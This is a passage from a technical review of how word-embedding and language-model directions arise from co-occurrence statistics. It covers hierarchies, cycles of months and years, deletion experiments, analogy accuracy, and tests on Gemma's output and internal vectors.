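which has eigenvalues 2.71 and 1.20. Its top left entry is the same 1.80 as for *flower* and *tree*, because *plant* and *animal* are also two steps apart. This is the key to the general proof. In a regular tree, the small matrix for a deep branching contains the matrix for a shallower one in its corner, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue. The main contrast at a broad branching therefore never comes after the main contrast at a narrower one.

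| Eigenvalue | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | all seven words | none |
| 2.71 | *plant*, *flower*, *tree* | *animal*, *bird*, *fish* |
| 1.80 | *flower* | *tree* |
| 1.80 | *bird* | *fish* |
| 1.73 | *flower*, *tree*, *bird*, *fish* | *organism* (and, weakly, *plant* and *animal*) |
| 1.20 | *plant*, *bird*, *fish* | *animal*, *flower*, *tree* |
| 1.06 | *organism* and the four specific words | *plant*, *animal* |

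Saxe and colleagues' network also separated animals from plants before it separated birds from fish, but it learned from lists of properties. In word embeddings, the same order follows from how often words occur near each other.

Because the eigenvalues are tied, PCA may return axes that mix the split between *flower* and *tree* with the split between *bird* and *fish*. Centring removes the "all words alike" pattern without changing the splits, but it raises the contrast between general and specific words from 1.73 to 1.81. Three directions are then nearly tied, so any of them may be a blend of all three.

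The space that the three directions span is much better determined. A standard result, the Davis–Kahan theorem, limits how far noise can tilt a group of eigenvectors:

$$\|\sin\Theta\|\le\frac{\|E\|}{\gamma}$$

$\Theta$ holds the angles between the old and the new subspace, $\|E\|$ is the size of the noise (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value), and $\gamma$ is the gap between the group's eigenvalues and all the others. The gap around these three is about 0.6, so by this bound, noise of size 0.06 could tilt their subspace by at most about 6 degrees. The individual axes could still turn almost freely within that subspace.

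Trees also produce tied eigenvalues where a word has more than two branches below it. Separating $b$ equal branches takes $b-1$ directions with the same eigenvalue, so three kinds of animal span a plane, just as the three topics of military, music and gardening did.

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on nouns from Wikipedia, after dropping ambiguous ones and giving each remaining noun a single parent. They sampled trees of 15 words in which every word above the bottom level has two branches. Only 21 starting words had enough descendants for this. For each tree they compared the leading $k$ eigenvectors of the theory ($V_k$) with those of the word vectors ($U_k$):

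$$g(k)=\frac1k\,\bigl\|U_k^\top V_k\bigr\|_F^2$$

The score is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and averages $k/15$ for a random subspace. The word vectors, which came from decomposing M\* directly, scored well above versions with shuffled labels. Seven-word trees allowed 144 starting words, and most of these trees also beat a stricter control that shuffled words only within each tree. Comparing whole subspaces makes sense because the theory doesn't determine the individual axes.

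The proof covers only symmetric trees, but WordNet is irregular. When sibling branches differ in size or shape, their contributions no longer cancel exactly, so the theory is only approximate. The formula for $f$ is also an average over thousands of pairs, and individual pairs can deviate from it a lot.

### Months, years and maps

Months and years lie on continuous scales rather than in the branches of a hierarchy. Karkada and colleagues (2026) assume that the association between two such words depends only on the interval between them, a property they call translation symmetry. January and February would then be as strongly associated as June and July, and also as December and January, because January follows December.

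Let $C(a)$ be the association of two months $a$ months apart, and try a wave $\cos(\theta j)$ as the pattern over the months $j$. Multiplying the table by this pattern gives

$$\sum_a C(a)\cos\bigl(\theta(j+a)\bigr)=\cos(\theta j)\,\sum_a C(a)\cos(\theta a)$$

The sine terms cancel because two months forward counts the same as two months back. The result is the original wave times a number, so the wave is an eigenvector if it fits a whole number of cycles into the year. A sine wave of the same wavelength has the same eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors almost always come in pairs.

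The four seasons are a small enough case to check by hand. Let each season's association with itself be 0.3, with its neighbours 0 and with the opposite season −0.3. The only non-zero eigenvalue of this table is 0.6, and it occurs twice. One choice of axes places the seasons on a circle, with *winter* at (0.55, 0), *spring* at (0, 0.55), *summer* at (−0.55, 0) and *autumn* at (0, −0.55). The horizontal axis contrasts *winter* with *summer*, and *spring* and *autumn* have the same position on it. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, which fits the table equally well, one axis contrasts *winter* and *autumn* with *spring* and *summer*, and the other contrasts *winter* and *spring* with *summer* and *autumn*. Each of these axes could be given a label, but none of them represents "season" by itself, because the concept takes up the whole plane.

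In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured how well real months fit the predicted pattern, using text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The average association for each interval between months accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the original values. The first four eigenvalues fell into two approximate pairs. In the plane of the first pair, the median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees, compared with 30 for months evenly spaced around a circle. After they rotated each plane to align the predicted positions with the actual ones, the average cosine between the two was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names.

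The second pair of components is easy to misread from word lists. Its waves complete two cycles a year, so months half a year apart fall at the same point. One end of such an axis could have *january* and *july*, and the other *april* and *october*. Such a list would probably fail a word intrusion test, even though the theory predicts this component.

Years run from past to future without wrapping around. For these, Karkada and colleagues assume that association falls exponentially with the interval, as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, where $x$ runs from −1 for the earliest year to 1 for the latest. The components are still waves, but each has its own eigenvalue,

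$$\lambda=\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}$$

where $k$ is the wave's frequency. Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues and so come first. The slowest is $\sin(kx)$, with $k=\pi-\arctan(\sigma k)$.

This component orders the years nearly chronologically, but the order reverses near both ends. If $\sigma=1$, then $k$ is about 2.03 and the wave peaks at $x=0.77$. For the years 1700 to 2020, the most extreme words would be the years near 1984 and 1736, while *2020* and *1700* would lie slightly nearer the middle. The next component contrasts the middle of the period with both ends, so early eighteenth-century years and recent ones would appear together at one pole. A label such as "wars" or "peace" for this group would have no basis.

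Time is still easy to recover by fitting a direction to several principal components together, even though no single component is a direction for "year". Karkada and colleagues prove that a direction fitted to the first $r$ components can predict a word's position with squared error that shrinks roughly as $1/r$, assuming the points are evenly spaced on a scale that wraps around. They confirm this scaling on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020.

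Places vary along two scales, latitude and longitude. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that the association between two states depends only on the distance between their centres. They computed the eigenvectors numerically because the states don't form a regular grid. The leading eigenvectors change slowly across the map, and those of word vectors trained on Wikipedia look similar.

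Real text breaks the symmetry in places. *May* is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the axes. Wikipedia has so many articles about the World Wars that the curve of the years has kinks around those wars. Months also co-occur with themselves at a rate that doesn't fit the formula, but this adds the same number to every diagonal cell, which shifts all the eigenvalues equally and doesn't change the eigenvectors. Because M\* has negative eigenvalues, the theory often gets the overall size of the components wrong, though it predicts their relative sizes and frequencies well.

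A wave-shaped component is weak evidence of anything specific to language. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes roughly sinusoidal components in small patches of photographs, where the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance and direction between them. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that even random drift produces wave-shaped components, so a turning point in a plot of principal components may be meaningless. The paper interprets one such turning point only because a separate measurement showed the same trend.

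### Several patterns in one vocabulary

Researchers chose the months and the sampled trees as small sets of words, and the leading components of twelve months need not be leading components of the whole vocabulary. They would be only if many other words also followed the seasons. Karkada and colleagues argue that many do, such as *ski*, which is associated with December, and *beach*, which is associated with August. In their model, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. This would also explain why the circle remains when they delete the co-occurrences between months, an experiment that the next section covers.

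They also combine seasons with two-valued attributes. If the two influence co-occurrence independently, their contributions to PMI add up, and each eigenvector can be either a seasonal wave or a pure attribute. Suppose that each of the four seasons has a noun and an adjective, such as *winter* and *wintry*, and that the association of two words rises by $\beta$ if they are the same part of speech and falls by $\beta$ otherwise. The two seasonal eigenvectors then each have eigenvalue 1.2, and the part-of-speech eigenvector has eigenvalue $8\beta$. At $\beta=0.2$, part of speech comes first with 1.6. At $\beta=0.1$, it comes third with 0.8. At $\beta=0.15$, all three eigenvalues equal 1.2, and PCA could return three axes that each mix part of speech with season.

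None of these theories predicts that the leading components of Wikipedia are biography, government and geography. Predicting this would require measuring how strongly each attribute, branch and scale affects the whole vocabulary, and how many words it covers.

### Naming an axis, a contrast or a plane

In these theories, a component has a single theme only if it corresponds to a two-valued attribute whose eigenvalue differs from all the others, although readers of word lists usually assume that every component has one. A branching in a hierarchy gives a contrast, so its label has to name both sides and the branch they belong to, such as "bird or fish, among animals". Words outside that branch lie near zero, which doesn't indicate whether they are more like birds or fish. A cyclic scale needs a plane, which takes two components to span.

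Some concepts need even more directions. Storan and colleagues generalise the argument to any rearrangement of words that leaves the table unchanged. If the association between two stars depended only on the angle between them in the sky, the tied directions would come in groups of three, five, seven and so on. They recovered star positions from co-occurrence in four astronomy books with 131,000 words in total. The median cosine between the recovered and true positions was 0.68, an error of about 47 degrees, and they calculate that so little text couldn't be expected to give a much better result. The predictions fit chords in Bach's chorales more closely. When they treated the 24 major and minor chords as words, the chords formed interlocking circles, with an average cosine of 0.98 between prediction and data.

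When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, we need a rule for deciding whether to name their axes separately. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, derive one by testing whether a model with two equal variances balances fit and simplicity better than a model with two different ones. With 1,000 samples, they recommend treating neighbouring eigenvalues as equal if they differ by less than 21 per cent. With 10,000 samples, their formula gives a threshold of about 8 per cent. The first two eigenvalues for *War and Peace* differ by more than either threshold. But the rule is only a rough guide for embeddings, because it assumes independent samples from a normal distribution, and word vectors are neither independent nor normally distributed.

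When eigenvalues are too close, Szwagier and Pennec advise interpreting the whole subspace, or rotating the axes within it to make them clearer. Rotation can help if the subspace contains separate contrasts, such as *flower* against *tree* and *bird* against *fish*. It can't help with the months, because for twelve points spaced evenly around a circle, varimax's sum of fourth powers is exactly the same at every angle, so no choice of axes scores better than another. The useful label, "time of year", applies to the plane as a whole.

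## Experiments that change the training objective, the corpus or the dimension

If an embedding's leading components come from the strongest patterns in a co-occurrence table, training with a different objective that approximates the same table should give nearly the same components. So should deleting a few cells from the table. Researchers have tried both, and have also varied the number of dimensions.

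### Five embeddings of the same text

Karkada and colleagues made five embeddings from their two billion words of Wikipedia, each with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. They trained word2vec and QWEM, and computed the other three by decomposing M\*, PMI, and positive PMI (PMI with negative values set to zero).

They then scored all five on standard tests. The Google analogy test contains questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" The answer is correct only if *queen* is the nearest word to *king* − *man* + *woman*, excluding the three words in the question. MEN and WordSim353 measure the rank correlation between vector similarity and human ratings.

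| Method | Google analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| QWEM | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| M\* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

QWEM and M\* come within three points of word2vec on analogies. Plain PMI does very badly because a least-squares fit concentrates on its extreme negative values, which come from word pairs that almost never co-occur. Positive PMI avoids this problem but still scores 16 points below M\*. M\* both keeps negative associations and limits strong positive ones, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these helps.

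The word2vec run used one random partner per true pair, fewer than the two to five usual for large corpora. Levy and Goldberg's decomposition of shifted PMI fell much further short of word2vec's objective with five partners than with one, so the comparison is worth repeating with five.

Positive PMI and word2vec score almost the same on the similarity tests, although personal names fill the first two components of one and only the first component of the other. Similarity scores are not evidence that any single direction is interpretable, because rotating the axes doesn't change the scores.

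Karkada and colleagues therefore compared the components directly. Each component is a pattern across the vocabulary. When two patterns are scaled to length one, their squared inner product is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, and it averages 0.0001 for random patterns over 10,000 words. The word2vec patterns overlap very closely with those of QWEM and less with those of positive PMI.

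The word lists are consistent with this. The listed ends of QWEM's first three components contain names, words about government and words about places (*bay*, *junction*, *southwest*), as in word2vec. Its tenth, eleventh and twelfth components match word2vec's eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth, which concern the military, education and Britain. The lists for the hundredth components have no words in common. A comparison of two word2vec runs would show how much of the remaining difference is due to chance. No outside readers took an intrusion test on these lists, so the match is evidence that the two programs learn the same directions, but not that people would agree on what to call them.

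### The source of the clean steps

QWEM simplifies word2vec by approximating the loss and giving every word pair equal weight. To separate the effects of these changes, Karkada and colleagues trained four models: one with neither change, two with one change each, and one with both. They trained them on a different corpus, 41 million words of contemporary American English and online news, using a vocabulary of 20,000 words, 150 dimensions and a context of 16 words.

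Equal weighting alone produced the clearly separate steps that the theory predicts, while the approximation alone hardly changed how the components grew. In ordinary word2vec the components mix slightly as they grow, so "one at a time" describes learning in the simplified model more accurately.

Equal weighting with the exact loss also caused the vectors to start growing without limit late in training. This is common with logistic losses, and the growth stopped once they used the approximate loss as well.

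The experiment also shows that the steps don't depend on Wikipedia or on a huge corpus, since its corpus is a different one and about fifty times smaller. But Karkada and colleagues plotted only the sizes of the components, without the word lists that would have shown whether names still come first in a corpus with no encyclopaedic biographies.

### Signal and noise in difference vectors

An analogy works if the difference between two words' vectors, such as *went* − *going*, is nearly the same for every pair in its family. Karkada and colleagues studied how these differences change with the number of dimensions. For each size $d$, they kept the leading $d$ eigenvectors of M\* instead of training a new model, which by their theory would give the same vectors.

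A handful of leading components, rather than a single one, account for most of what the differences within a family have in common. For *went* − *going* and similar pairs, many of these components concern history or change over time.

To measure how consistent a family is, they put its differences in the rows of a table $R$ and computed

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lambda_{\max}(G)}{\operatorname{tr}(G)/\operatorname{rank}(G)},\qquad G=RR^{\top}$$

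$G$ holds the inner products between the differences. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) divides the largest eigenvalue of $G$ by the average of its non-zero eigenvalues. With 30 differences, the SNR is 1 if they are perpendicular to each other and equal in length, and close to 30 if they are almost parallel.

Suppose that each of 30 differences is a shared vector plus a noise vector, and the noise vectors are perpendicular to the shared vector and to one another.

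| Stage | Squared length of shared part | Squared length of noise | SNR | Cosine between two differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| few dimensions | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10.7 | 0.33 |
| more | 1 | 1 | 15.5 | 0.50 |
| many | 1 | 4 | 6.8 | 0.20 |

The SNR rises while new components still add to the shared part, then falls once they add mainly noise. Karkada and colleagues found this rise and fall in the real vectors. But part of the rise comes from the formula itself. The SNR can't exceed the rank of $G$, which can't exceed the number of dimensions, so a five-dimensional embedding can't have an SNR above 5, however consistent its differences are.

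The other eigenvalues of $G$ support the description of signal plus noise. They follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which gives the eigenvalues expected from a large table of random numbers, and a single eigenvalue is well above them. In every family, the average difference accounts for more than 90 per cent of that large eigenvalue. The fit is somewhat flexible because Karkada and colleagues adjusted one of its parameters by hand, and the best value often implied far fewer dimensions than the vectors have. The researchers suggest that the noise is stronger in some directions than in others.

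### Why accuracy stays high

Families with a higher peak SNR also tend to have higher analogy accuracy, but accuracy often stays high in large embeddings after the SNR has fallen. This is because an answer's score depends only on whether it is the word closest to the predicted point, however far away it is. For "France is to Paris as Japan is to what?", *tokyo* only has to be closer than any other word.

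Adding dimensions moves an analogy's predicted point further from the right word, but it also moves all the words further apart. The typical size of the cosine between two random vectors is 0.32 in 10 dimensions and 0.07 in 200. Karkada and colleagues found that the cosine between the predicted point and the right word drops steeply as the number of dimensions grows. The ratio of that cosine to the right word's highest cosine with any word outside the analogy stays roughly level.

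High accuracy on the analogy test is weak evidence that the differences between word vectors are parallel. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) reviews earlier measurements in which the differences for pairs that share a relation were closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more alike than those for mismatched pairs. Other properties, such as *king* already being close to *queen*, also raise accuracy, and parallel differences contribute only a little.

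### Accuracy by number of eigenvectors

Korchinski and colleagues plotted analogy accuracy on Wikipedia against the number of eigenvectors kept, for each family in the Google test. Accuracy appears with few eigenvectors, then rises and levels off. A logarithmic table did better throughout than a table of plain ratios. (They added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, to avoid infinite values.)

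Their attribute model explains the rise. If royalty is a stronger attribute than gender, the two leading eigenvectors are the pattern common to all words and the pattern for royalty. With only these two, *king* and *queen* lie at the same point, so no analogy about gender can work until the third eigenvector separates them.

In a simulation with eight attributes and 256 words, the logarithmic table reached 100 per cent accuracy with eight eigenvectors and stayed there. The ratio table also has eigenvectors for combinations of attributes. When all the attributes had nearly the same strength, the ratio table reached 100 per cent only with 9, 37 or 93 eigenvectors, the sizes that include a complete set of combinations. When the strengths varied widely, as they do in real text, its accuracy peaked and then declined as more combinations were included.

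Noise limits the logarithmic table too. In a vocabulary of $V$ words, random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ produce eigenvalues of up to about $2\sigma\sqrt V$. Each eigenvalue is divided among $V$ words, so each noise component adds at most about $2\sigma/\sqrt V$ to a typical vector's squared length. Roughly $\sqrt V/\sigma$ such components would obscure an attribute that contributes about 1. For 10,000 words, that is about 100 components if $\sigma$ is 1 and about 1,000 if $\sigma$ is 0.1. In the simulations, accuracy broke down at sizes that followed this rule.

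Studies that retrained embeddings with different numbers of dimensions also found that scores level off. *Evaluating Word Embedding Hyper-Parameters for Similarity and Analogy Tasks* (2018) tried 20 to 500 dimensions and found that scores changed very little beyond 200. *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings* (2016) found that they level off at about 300.

### Different context windows

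The same two studies varied the context. In the 2018 experiments, which used windows of 1 to 32 words, scores changed little once the window exceeded 4 words. The 2016 experiments found a clearer effect by separating topical similarity from functional similarity, which is similarity between words that play the same role. Topical similarity scores were highest with the widest windows and fell as the windows narrowed. Functional similarity scores were highest when the contexts were made of grammatically linked words. These results support the rule of thumb that wide windows favour topics, but only indirectly, because a better score on topical similarity doesn't show which topics appear in the leading components or whether any component represents just one topic.

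*Principal Word Vectors* measures the total spread of the vectors, which relates more directly to the components. The spread shrinks as the context word is further away, and it is larger when the contexts are parts of speech instead of words. Word lists at several window sizes would be needed to show whether the order of the components also changes.

The window can also affect results by changing the amount of data. In a sensitivity check on 363 descriptions, Freyaldenhoven compared windows of 5 to 50 words with one that covered the whole text. Results from a direct decomposition showed a clear trend, but those from word2vec did not. The co-occurrence table had about six million cells, and the number of word pairs fell from roughly eighty million with the full text to a few million with the narrowest window. Narrowing the window on a small corpus therefore also adds noise, which could reorder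 components with similar eigenvalues.

### Deleting the pairs in an analogy

In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested whether an embedding learns the relation between countries and capitals from sentences such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain". For each relation they studied, they removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair and trained again. In a stricter version, they removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's whole list, such as *Madrid* and *France*.

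Deleting sentences also leaves less training text for each word, so as a control, Chiang and colleagues replaced each deleted sentence with two others, each containing one of the two words. They trained 300-dimensional word2vec vectors on about 105 million sentences from the web. The table gives the percentage of analogies completed correctly.

| Relation | Full text | Pairs removed | Pairs replaced | Any two removed | Any two replaced |
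|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six (Google test) | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| Family (*king*, *queen*) | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| People and occupations | 45.1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 34.9 |
| Opposites (*before*, *after*) | 27.6 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 35.1 |

Removing the pairs lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average, so most of the accuracy on the test doesn't come from sentences that state the relation. For people and occupations, accuracy fell to 12.0 per cent in the harsher version but recovered to 34.9 per cent in the control with replacement sentences, so most of the loss came from having less text about those people. For opposites, accuracy rose when the pairs were removed. Results on Wikipedia were similar, with average accuracy falling from 59.0 to 52.0 per cent.

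Accuracy on capitals fell by more than a third, and replacement sentences barely helped. For the Spanish counterpart of *Canberra*, the altered embedding ranked *Barcelona* and *Valencia* highest and *Madrid* fifth. It still returned large Spanish cities but no longer singled out the capital. A plot of the first two principal components of countries and capitals looked much the same before and after. The broad arrangement therefore survives, but some specific facts depend on the deleted sentences.

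Korchinski and colleagues ran a simpler version on Wikipedia. They set the association of each pair in a family to zero in the table, without changing the text. Analogy accuracy hardly fell at moderate dimension, but it eventually broke down when they kept many eigenvectors, because the deletion adds noisy eigenvectors.

Their explanation is that a relation such as gender affects thousands of words, while the deletion changes only a few cells. If each word loses its association with one partner, no eigenvalue can move by more than the largest deleted value. Even for a pair that co-occurs 150 times as often as expected by chance, that value is only about 5. An attribute of strength 0.1 that affects 10,000 words has an eigenvalue of about 1,000. If it affected only 100 words, the eigenvalue would be about 10, and the deletion could change it substantially. By this argument, the largest losses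 should occur for relations that affect few other words.

Text often lacks the relevant word pairs. Fournier and Dunbar searched the text8 sample of Wikipedia for the cross pairs in a set of analogies, such as *king* and *woman*. Only 16 per cent of these pairs appeared within a five-word window, yet vectors trained on that text reached the usual scores.

### Deleting the months

The circle of months is a harder case for this explanation, because the theory of translation symmetry derives it from the associations between the months themselves. In their 2026 paper, Karkada and colleagues set all of those associations to zero and decomposed the altered table, keeping 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their vectors were close to the deleted associations.

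The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment changed only 144 of 625 million cells. Deleting the sentences would also have removed evidence linking the months to other words.

The proposed explanation for the circle's survival is that many of those other words, such as *ski* and *beach*, also follow the seasons. To test this, Karkada and colleagues decomposed a table with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without any associations between months. The months came out in the right order, but they did not when the number words from *one* to *seventeen* replaced the seasonal words.

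The seasonal words were chosen by how closely their vectors followed the cycle of the months, so their good results are unsurprising. Words drawn at random from the vocabulary are a fairer test. Using more of them also made the reconstructed circle more accurate, though accuracy improved more slowly than with the seasonal words.

In the earlier example of the four seasons, each season had an association of 0.3 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −0.3 with the opposite season. We now set all of these to zero and add *ski*, *blossom*, *beach* and *harvest*. Each added word has an association of 0.3 with its own season, −0.3 with the opposite season and 0 with everything else. The table has the eigenvalues 0.6 and −0.6, each twice. The two positive components put *winter* at (0.39, 0), *spring* at (0, 0.39), *summer* at (−0.39, 0) and *autumn* at (0, −0.39). The seasons again form a circle,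 which now comes entirely from their associations with other words.

Karkada and colleagues claim this robustness only for moderate dimensions, and they don't report a size at which the circle disappears. The reason to expect such a size depends on the vectors being able to reproduce the table exactly, including the zeros between months, when there are as many dimensions as words. The inner products between word vectors can match the table exactly only if it has no negative eigenvalues. The altered table must have some, because it has zeros on its diagonal in rows that aren't entirely zero.

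In the example with the seasons, separate word and context tables can fit all four components. The products of the seasons' word and context vectors are then zero, as the table requires. The inner products between the seasons' word vectors are 0.3 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbours and −0.3 for opposites. These equal the deleted associations because the added words follow the seasons in the same pattern. The circle can therefore survive even at full dimension, but only a sweep over larger dimensions would show whether it does on Wikipedia.

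## The same directions in large language models

A word embedding gives *bank* the same vector in every sentence. A large language model also has fixed input and output vectors for each token, but in between, each layer computes new vectors that depend on the preceding text. A claim about directions "in a language model" can therefore refer to the input vectors, the output vectors, or the vectors computed at a particular layer.

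The output vectors are the closest relatives of a word embedding. To predict the next token, the model compares its final internal vector $h$ with the output vector $u_y$ of every token $y$:

$$P(y\mid\text{preceding text})=\frac{e^{h\cdot u_y}}{\sum_z e^{h\cdot u_z}}$$

A token becomes more likely as its inner product with $h$ increases, much as word2vec scores a pair of words by the inner product of their vectors.

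### Hierarchies in Gemma's output vectors

Nava and Wyart tested whether the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, also separate broad categories before narrow ones. They used 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma, each matched to one WordNet sense. For each sampled tree of 15 words, they took the matrix of inner products between the words' output vectors and compared its leading eigenvectors with those their theory predicts. The prediction uses the curve they had fitted to Wikipedia co-occurrences, without adjusting it for Gemma.

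To get one number per tree, they summed the alignment score $g(k)$ over all subspace sizes, after subtracting what a random subspace would score:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{15}\left(g(k)-\frac{k}{15}\right)$$

This sum averages 0 for random subspaces and would be 7 for a perfect match. The score is the average of this sum over up to 5,000 trees for each of the 21 starting words. Gemma's vectors, like the word vectors, scored well above versions with shuffled labels. In the tree of organisms, Gemma's leading patterns also came in the predicted order, with the contrast between plants and animals ahead of the one between birds and fish.

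The number of trees overstates the amount of evidence, because trees from the same starting word share many words. The main test whitened Gemma's vectors over the whole vocabulary. Whitening leaves the full vocabulary with no leading subspace, so the result concerns the leading directions of each set of 15 words. Nava and Wyart got similar results without whitening.

The match is much weaker inside the model than in the output vectors. When Gemma and a small Llama model were given single words such as "Animal", the vectors from the middle layer still aligned better than with shuffled labels. The layer and prompt weren't optimized, so other choices might give a closer match.

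### Months, years and states inside the model

In their 2026 study, Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts instead of single words, such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776", and recorded the internal vector at the last token. In plots of the leading components, the months form a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open, rippled curve, as they do in word embeddings. The leading patterns for the US states vary slowly across the map, as the theory predicts.

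Karkada and colleagues had left out *May* for word embeddings, but they could include it for Gemma because the prompt makes clear that it is a month. With such a prompt, the representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from one layer to the next.

Language models bring a new problem because the way they split text into tokens can affect the components. Gemma 2 splits a year into single digits, and 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar vectors because they end in the same digits. For the states, the first component distinguished names with two tokens, such as *West Virginia*, *New York* and *North Dakota*. Karkada and colleagues recognised this and left the component out of their comparison with the theory. Someone who saw only the list of states might have looked for a geographical or political theme.

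These results support the view that word statistics are enough to produce the geometry. Word embeddings learn only from how often words occur together, and they produce the same circles and curves, so a circle of months in Gemma doesn't require a mechanism specific to calendars. Karkada and colleagues also cite work in which language models learn correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex patterns. Later learning could then build on this existing geometry.

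The agreement doesn't prove that Gemma's circle came from those statistics. A circle could also form because it helps the model answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. The experiments that deleted co-occurrences between months used word embeddings, so retraining a language model on altered text would be a more direct test.

### Singular vectors in next-token prediction

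Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a different task from word2vec's. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) works out which table this task leads a model to decompose. The table has a row for each word and a column for each context, meaning a stretch of preceding text. A cell is 1 if the word follows that context anywhere in the training data and 0 otherwise. The paper then subtracts each column's average from the cells in that column. Unlike PMI or M\*, this table doesn't record how often a word follows a context.

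Suppose that only *dog* and *wolf* follow "The organism that hunts in groups is", and only *tulip* and *apple* follow "The organism that grows roots is". After centring, every cell in the table is 0.5 or −0.5. The table has a single pattern, which separates the animals from the plants and has a singular value of about 1.41.

For a simplified model, the word vectors end up as

$$W\propto U\,\Sigma^{1/2}R$$

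where $U$ and $\Sigma$ hold the table's singular vectors and singular values and $R$ is a rotation. Zhao and Thrampoulidis call each singular direction a concept. The result assumes endless training and at least as many dimensions as words, whereas Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions for 256,128 tokens. The table itself is a stand-in for the exact one, with a proof for symmetric cases and experiments for the rest.

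Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that a model learns the strong patterns first, as word2vec does, if it is trained with a squared-error loss and small starting weights. A two-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on sentences about organisms could distinguish animals from plants after 20 passes through the data. It learned finer distinctions, such as "lives in water", between passes 40 and 200.

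On ordinary text, however, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that single singular vectors were not interpretable. They used 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts of two to six words, from a collection of simple stories and from Wikipedia. Themes appeared only when they grouped words by the signs of their positions along the top five to seven vectors, which gives 32 groups for five vectors and 128 for seven. The groups included past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names in the stories, and months, numbers and units in Wikipedia. The same method also produced readable groups from the word vectors of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

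Different tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the readable first components of the Wikipedia word embeddings. The next word after a short phrase depends heavily on grammar, while a window of 32 neighbouring words carries more information about the topic. Musil found a similar contrast between translation systems and word2vec. The vocabularies also differ in size, at 1,000 and 10,000 words.

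Zhao and Thrampoulidis also used k-means to group the words by distance within the same leading subspace, and again found past-tense verbs and proper names. These categories therefore belong to the subspace rather than to particular singular vectors. The evidence for the labels is fairly weak, since it is only word clouds of up to 40 top words. With up to 128 groups, some would probably seem coherent by chance.

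### What moving along a direction does

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and colleagues define concept directions by their effect on a model's output rather than by word statistics. As Nava and Wyart describe this account, moving the model's internal vector along a concept's direction should make that concept more likely in the output without affecting unrelated concepts. For example, moving from *bird* towards *fish* should change the kind of animal without changing the probability that the text is about an animal.

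At the last layer, the effect of a move follows from the prediction formula. Adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ changes the log-odds of token $y$ against token $z$ by

$$\alpha\,v\cdot(u_y-u_z)$$

Suppose $v$ has an inner product of 1 with the output vectors of *owl* and *eagle* and −1 with that of *trout*. With $\alpha=1$, the odds of *owl* against *trout* rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, while the odds of *owl* against *eagle* don't change. The formula gives the effect of deliberately moving $h$ along $v$, but it doesn't show that the model itself does this when it processes text, and it doesn't apply to earlier layers.

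The functional account also predicts a particular geometry for hierarchies. The vector for *bird* should equal the vector for *animal* plus a refinement at right angles to it. Park and Choe's group tested this by computing

$$\cos(\ell_{\text{bird}}-\ell_{\text{animal}},\ \ell_{\text{animal}})$$

which should be near 0. Nava and Wyart repeated the test on Gemma's output vectors and on artificial vectors that they built only from the Wikipedia curve. The cosines clustered near 0 in both cases, and moved away from it when they replaced each parent with a random concept. The right angles are therefore not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies.

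Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report another objection, that the comparison with random parents is too easy. Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and whitening can make random vectors more so. If two unrelated vectors have equal length, the cosine in this test is about −0.71 whatever the model has learned, so we should expect a shift away from 0 for random parents.

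Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation of concepts "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The second half of this claim goes further than their evidence. Word statistics alone can produce the geometry, but function could also contribute to it in Gemma. The two accounts are also compatible, because the statistical account explains where a direction comes from and the functional account explains what it does.

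Showing that a model uses a direction requires changing the model's internal vectors and observing the effect on its output. In the best-known example, which Lee and colleagues cite, strengthening a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet steered the model's answers towards the bridge. None of the alignment scores for Gemma involve such an intervention.

### More features than dimensions

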